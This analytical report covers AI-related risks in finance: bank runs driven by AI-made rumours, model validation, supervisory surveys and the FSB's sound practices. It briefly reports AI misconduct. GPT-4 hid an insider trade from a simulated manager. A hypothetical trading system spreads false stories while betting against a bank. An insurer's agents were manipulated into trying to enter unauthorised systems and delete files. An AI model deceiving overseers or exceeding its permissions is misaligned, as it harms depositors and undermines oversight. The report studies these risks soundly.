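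None of this research is really about disinformation, because the bad news that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were passing on was mostly accurate. The bank had made large losses on its bonds and had failed to raise capital. The FSB found "some evidence" that social media had an influence, and a potential for rumors and false information to speed up future runs. A commentary published by Lawfare overstates this finding when it says that the FSB "confirmed" that social media manipulation influenced depositors. The case shows how quickly a weak bank can lose its deposits once people are worried, but it doesn't show that false information could cause a similar run on a healthy bank.

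### Would people act on an AI-made rumor?

In a February 2025 study, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to create false content suggesting that customers' money was not safe, and showed samples to people in Britain. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% of the 500 people polled said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing it, and another 27.2% said somewhat likely.

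The researchers then projected that 1,000 advertisements in a real campaign would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, the withdrawals would total about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also shared the content. The researchers concluded that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

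The weak point is inferring what people would do from what they said. Telling a pollster that you would move your money is easy, but moving it means opening another account, rearranging bills and perhaps checking whether the story is true. People in a poll also pay attention to what they are shown, whereas most people ignore most advertisements. The projection allows very little for any of this. Only 336 in every 1,000 people said they were extremely likely to act, so even if all of them did, reaching 405 would require 69 more from the less certain group. The projection also assumes that each person would move an entire average balance.

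About four million customers with the average balance of £8,267 would have to empty their accounts to match the deposits Silicon Valley Bank lost in a day. That balance is far below the £85,000 that Britain's deposit guarantee covered at the time, so most of these customers had little reason to withdraw their money even if the rumor was true. A campaign aimed at a few hundred large depositors might do more damage, but those depositors are also the most likely to have better information.

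The study is more useful as evidence of how quickly false stories can be produced. In one test the researchers generated 1,000 tweets in under a minute, so a hostile group could flood social media with a story about a bank before the bank had drafted a reply. Revolut, a London-based financial technology company, said it monitors for emerging threats in real time. Its head of financial crime, Woody Malouf, thought an industry-wide event of this kind was unlikely but possible. The FSB had suggested in 2024 that banks and authorities consider monitoring social media for early warnings. This would be cheap and would help them respond to true stories as well as false ones.

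### A trading system that lies

People chose to deceive in all these cases, but the FSB also considered an AI system that might deceive without being told to. Its example, the trading system that spreads false stories about a bank while betting against the bank's shares, came from a 2024 speech by the American bank regulator Michael Hsu. In this example, the designers did not want the system to do this but failed to rule it out, because it is hard to list in advance everything a system must not do.

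The FSB did not cite a case in which this had happened. Its closest evidence was several studies of collusion, in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating with one another. This supports part of the argument, because the algorithms found a harmful way to make money that nobody had asked for. But they could only set prices. A system would need much more to carry out the scheme the FSB described, including access to a trading account, a way to publish stories and some understanding of how depositors would react.

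Some evidence also suggests that language models can act dishonestly in pursuit of profit. In a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, a British AI safety group, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to perform. It traded on an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason from its simulated manager. The researchers designed the situation to encourage this behavior, so the result shows that it is possible, not that it is common. Misleading one simulated manager is also much simpler than deceiving a bank's depositors.

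A person could carry out the same scheme deliberately, using AI to write the stories and placing the trades by hand. This seems more likely for now, because it requires a criminal with some money but no misaligned AI system. Market regulators could look for both kinds of scheme by checking who placed large bets against a bank shortly before a false story about it began to spread.

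## Model risk, data quality and governance: what firms and supervisors report

A bank's own models can also harm it, without any attacker. The FSB's reasoning here is persuasive, because the checks banks use to catch a bad model work less well on a large language model. The evidence of how often models fail is weaker. Much of it comes from firms' own reports, and the recorded failures have been small or involved older kinds of AI.

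### How banks check a model

Banks have checked their models for decades. Before a bank uses an ordinary credit-scoring model, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default, someone who did not build it checks the method for faults. This step is called independent validation. Reviewers also assess the data used to train the model, including whether the people in it resemble the bank's own customers. Once the model is running, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 5% did, something is wrong. The bank keeps monitoring the model because one that worked last year can fail when the economy changes.

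The FSB argued in 2024 that AI can make models harder to validate. A validator can read a scoring formula and ask why income counts for so much, but nobody can tell why a language model gave an answer by reading its billions of parameters. This limited explainability makes it harder to judge whether a model suits its task and to find independent validators who know enough to challenge its developers. People with the skills to build AI models were already scarce and expensive.

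Data quality is hard to check because a bank that buys a ready-trained model often can't find out what the developer trained it on. The FSB also pointed to a problem with synthetic data, which developers may use when real data runs short or raises privacy concerns. Continued reliance on it leaves a model with less information about rare events, such as financial crises.

Comparing a model's outputs with outcomes is simple when the output is a number. Language models usually produce free text, so someone has to decide what counts as an error and then read enough of the text to count the errors. The FSB called this more challenging, "though not impossible". Generative models also sometimes hallucinate, producing confident but false statements that are harder to spot because they look like correct answers.

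Error rates also depend on the system around the model. In *FinanceBench* (2023), Pranab Islam and colleagues tested models on questions about companies' financial filings. GPT-4 Turbo gave a wrong answer or none to 81% of 150 questions when it had to search a shared store of filings, but got 79% right when the researchers gave it the relevant filing. Those models are now very old and current ones should do much better, but a bank still has to test the whole system it plans to use rather than rely on a supplier's score for the model alone.

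Explainability doesn't guarantee that a model is checked well, either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades. Earlier that year it had adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk. Staff updated the model's spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. Anyone could have read that formula, yet the bank's validators approved the model. JPMorgan still made a profit of more than $21 billion that year, so even a loss this large did not become a financial crisis.

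### What a test of 200 summaries can tell a bank

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to summarize the finances of companies applying for loans. Staff check 200 summaries against the companies' accounts and find material errors in 6, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably consistent with that result, is roughly 1% to 6%. If the bank produces 10,000 summaries a year, it should expect about 100 to 600 with material errors.

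The result from the sample is useful, but it assumes that future summaries will resemble the ones tested, and in a crisis they won't. Companies in trouble have unusual accounts, with emergency loans, broken loan conditions and large write-downs, and a sample from a calm year contains few of these. The errors may also stop being independent. If the model misreads a new type of government-backed loan, it could make the same mistake about every company that has one, and the bank would misjudge many borrowers in the same direction at once.

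Simpler models had similar problems in 2020, when about a third of the banks in a Bank of England survey said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. The FSB thought serious inaccuracies might be more likely in a crisis, when limited explainability would also make them slower to diagnose and fix.

After a supplier updates its model, the 3% error rate measured on the old version no longer applies, because the new version may make new mistakes even if it is better on average. Repeating the same test may not show whether the error rate has risen. The bank would have to check about 750 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 3% to 6%. With 200 from each, it would miss the doubling more often than not.

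The staff doing the checking also make mistakes, which the confidence interval does not account for. If they catch only two-thirds of the errors, the best estimate of the true error rate is 4.5%.

### What firms tell regulators

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms about these matters for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which reports answers from 118 firms. It found that 75% were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years. In 2022 the figures were 58% and 14%. The FSB's 72% for 2022 is the sum of those two figures, so comparing it with the 75% using AI in 2024 understates the growth in adoption.

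A third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model suppliers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model suppliers, and the top three cloud companies accounted for 73% of mentions of cloud suppliers. Large general-purpose models, which include large language models, made up 17% of uses.

Some 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Even the companies that build large language models don't claim to understand them completely, so the 34% presumably use simpler models or define understanding loosely. Of all the firms, 84% had made someone accountable for AI. This suggests that in about half of the firms or more, someone was responsible for systems the firm did not claim to understand fully. Knot later said that senior managers should have to prove they were in control,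 which would be difficult for many of them.

Other answers were more reassuring. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance and 16% as high, and 2% of uses involved decisions made entirely without people. But a low-importance tool can become critical without anyone deciding it should, if staff gradually stop doing the task themselves.

These self-reports have limits. A firm can report only the AI it knows about, which may leave out a chatbot that employees use without permission or a feature that a software supplier added without telling the firm. Firms also have an incentive to tell a regulator that they are in control. Most importantly, the survey did not test any models, so it can't show whether firms that claimed to understand their models had fewer errors. AI also changes quickly, and the survey's figures were two years old by the end of 2026.

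### What regulators can see

For its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the FSB surveyed its member authorities and found that most were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked common definitions, which made figures hard to compare across countries, and they struggled to identify which AI services were critical to firms.

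The FSB proposed indicators to fill some of these gaps, including how critical a supplier's service is, how easily firms could replace it and how concentrated the market is. These would help a regulator identify which supplier's failure would hurt the most firms, but would be much less useful for judging whether the supplier's model gives correct answers. A regulator could learn more about accuracy by asking firms for error rates and incident records, but the figures would be comparable only if firms counted errors the same way.

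Some supervisors have looked at firms' documents as well as their survey answers. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms' conduct, reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 firms for *Beware the gap* (2024). Nearly half of the firms had no policies on fairness or bias toward consumers in their use of AI. One firm relied on a "black box" model for credit-risk scores and could not explain applicants' scores. ASIC worried that firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls, a concern the FSB also raised a few weeks later. The review covered AI in use or development in December 2023, when generative AI was still a small share of the AI these firms were using.

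### Failures on record

During testing, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, into trying to enter computer systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The FSB used the insurer as a case study in its 2026 guidance, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The insurer's controls worked in the sense that testing caught the problem. But firms that agree to appear in a regulator's collection of good practice are probably more careful than most, and the case doesn't show how many others have deployed similar agents without such a test.

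Failures in live use have tended to involve older technology. The American property company Zillow bought houses at prices based partly on its own forecasts, misjudged where the market was going, and in 2021 wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. It then closed its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. This is the kind of failure the FSB feared, in which a model goes wrong as the market changes and the firm is slow to notice, although Zillow was not a bank and its forecasts did not come from a language model.

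In 2025 Earnest, a student lender, reached a $2.5 million settlement with the attorney general of Massachusetts, who alleged that it had not adequately tested its AI lending models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-center jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision, apologized and admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed. Both were failures of governance more than of technology, and neither came close to threatening the lender's survival.

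American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Very few people were using generative AI in 2021, so almost any later number of lawsuits would have been a large percentage increase. The lawsuits also include disputes, such as those over copyright, that have little to do with whether a bank's model works.

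Public records probably miss most model errors, because a bank that finds a bad summary corrects it and has no reason to announce it. The short list of known failures is therefore weak evidence that the models are reliable, though it is stronger evidence that no error has yet been too large to hide.

### The FSB's 12 sound practices

In June 2026 the FSB moved from analyzing the problem to advising firms. Its consultation offered a "menu" of 12 sound practices, mainly for boards and senior managers (FSB, 2026). Four of the practices concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and eight cover individual uses of AI from the first idea to retirement.

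Several respond directly to the problems of 2024. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a set of slides for an outreach event, advises firms to choose more explainable AI "if appropriate and feasible" or consider compensating controls. At the invented bank above, such a control might require a loan officer to read the original accounts before approving any loan over a certain size. These controls are meant to limit the damage that models can do if they remain opaque.

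Other practices for firms include keeping records of where they use AI, testing it before and after deployment, and providing human oversight suited to the risk. The slides also warn that autonomous agents can take unauthorized actions or leak data "at speed", which makes human oversight harder. A person can't review each step of an agent that takes hundreds of steps a minute the way they can review a loan summary before anyone acts on it.

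The FSB received about 120 responses to its consultation and published them in August. The respondents listed in FSB (2026) include banks, insurers, trade bodies and many companies that sell AI or compliance services. Public-interest groups such as Better Markets and Finance Watch were a small minority. The Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026), which is unsurprising because the advice is voluntary.

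The final version of the FSB's sound practices, published on 15 October, is still voluntary. It keeps the draft's 12 themes and adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. DIGIT reports that larger institutions, and those using AI in critical functions, may need stronger safeguards than smaller ones. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicted that the draft practices would influence supervisors despite being voluntary, and advised firms to compare their own arrangements with them. Non-binding FSB advice usually gains force when national supervisors start asking banks why they don't follow it.

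A firm that followed all of these sensible practices would probably catch many errors, but the practices do less about errors that many firms share. The FSB noted in its 2024 report that firms could worsen a market crisis if they all used "kill switches" to shut down their automated systems at the same moment. Each firm would be exercising good human oversight, yet the market could have too few buyers. Only an authority that can see across firms could spot that danger in advance.

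### American regulators set generative AI aside

In 2024 the FSB argued that firms subject to existing model-risk rules were already responsible for their AI models. One of its examples was SR 11-7, American guidance from 2011 on how banks should validate and monitor models. The three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

The new model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say it sets no enforceable standards and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it.

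Even without the exclusion, the guidance might not have covered many language models, because it defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and a written credit summary is not one. The Bank of England's 2023 principles for banks also cover qualitative outputs. An international bank could therefore face formal expectations about an AI system in London that don't apply to the same system in New York. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from a consulting firm, describes international approaches as increasingly divergent.

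Under the exclusion, American banks still have a general duty to operate safely, but the most specific guidance on how to check models no longer covers those that are hardest to check. The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", and on 9 July CRA still described that request as planned.

One argument for waiting is that detailed rules written in April 2026 might already be out of date, and the 2011 guidance suited models that gave the same answer every time. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favors lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). She also chairs the FSB committee to which the GFMA addressed its comments on the sound practices. Lighter regulation is compatible with those practices if supervisors can tell which uses are low-risk, but they have had the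 most trouble getting that information.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

Participants in the 2024 roundtable in Paris thought the existing rules covered AI well enough, and Knot took a similar view that summer. Their best argument is that the rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A bank is responsible for its lending decisions whether it uses a clerk, a formula or a language model to help make them, so a supervisor can punish bad lending without a special law on AI. Rules for a particular technology can also give firms a reason to relabel their software to avoid those rules.

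The FSB's more cautious position, that "more work may be needed", has held up better. The rules are clear about which firm is responsible. They assume it can inspect its model, or at least get the necessary information from its supplier, but a small bank has little power to make a large technology company reveal its training data.

British legislators went further in January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a wait-and-see approach that it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests, which would at least produce evidence that surveys of firms can't.

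Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, doubt that better checks inside firms would be enough. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they argue that AI has the least data to learn from in crises, when the stakes are highest, because crises are rare and each one is different. They also expect AI to speed crises up, so that what once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. A supervisor who relies on quarterly reports and meetings would learn of such a crisis after it had happened.

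They want authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them to those of private firms to test how the firms would react to a shock, and prepare emergency lending that starts automatically. Their case rests mainly on theory, since no crisis driven by AI has yet occurred. But the first half of their argument, about the shortage of crisis data, does not depend on a forecast about AI, because that shortage already limits every model a bank uses. Automatic lending could encourage firms to take more risk if they expect a rescue. The practical obstacle is staffing, because regulators already short of technical skills would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the banks.
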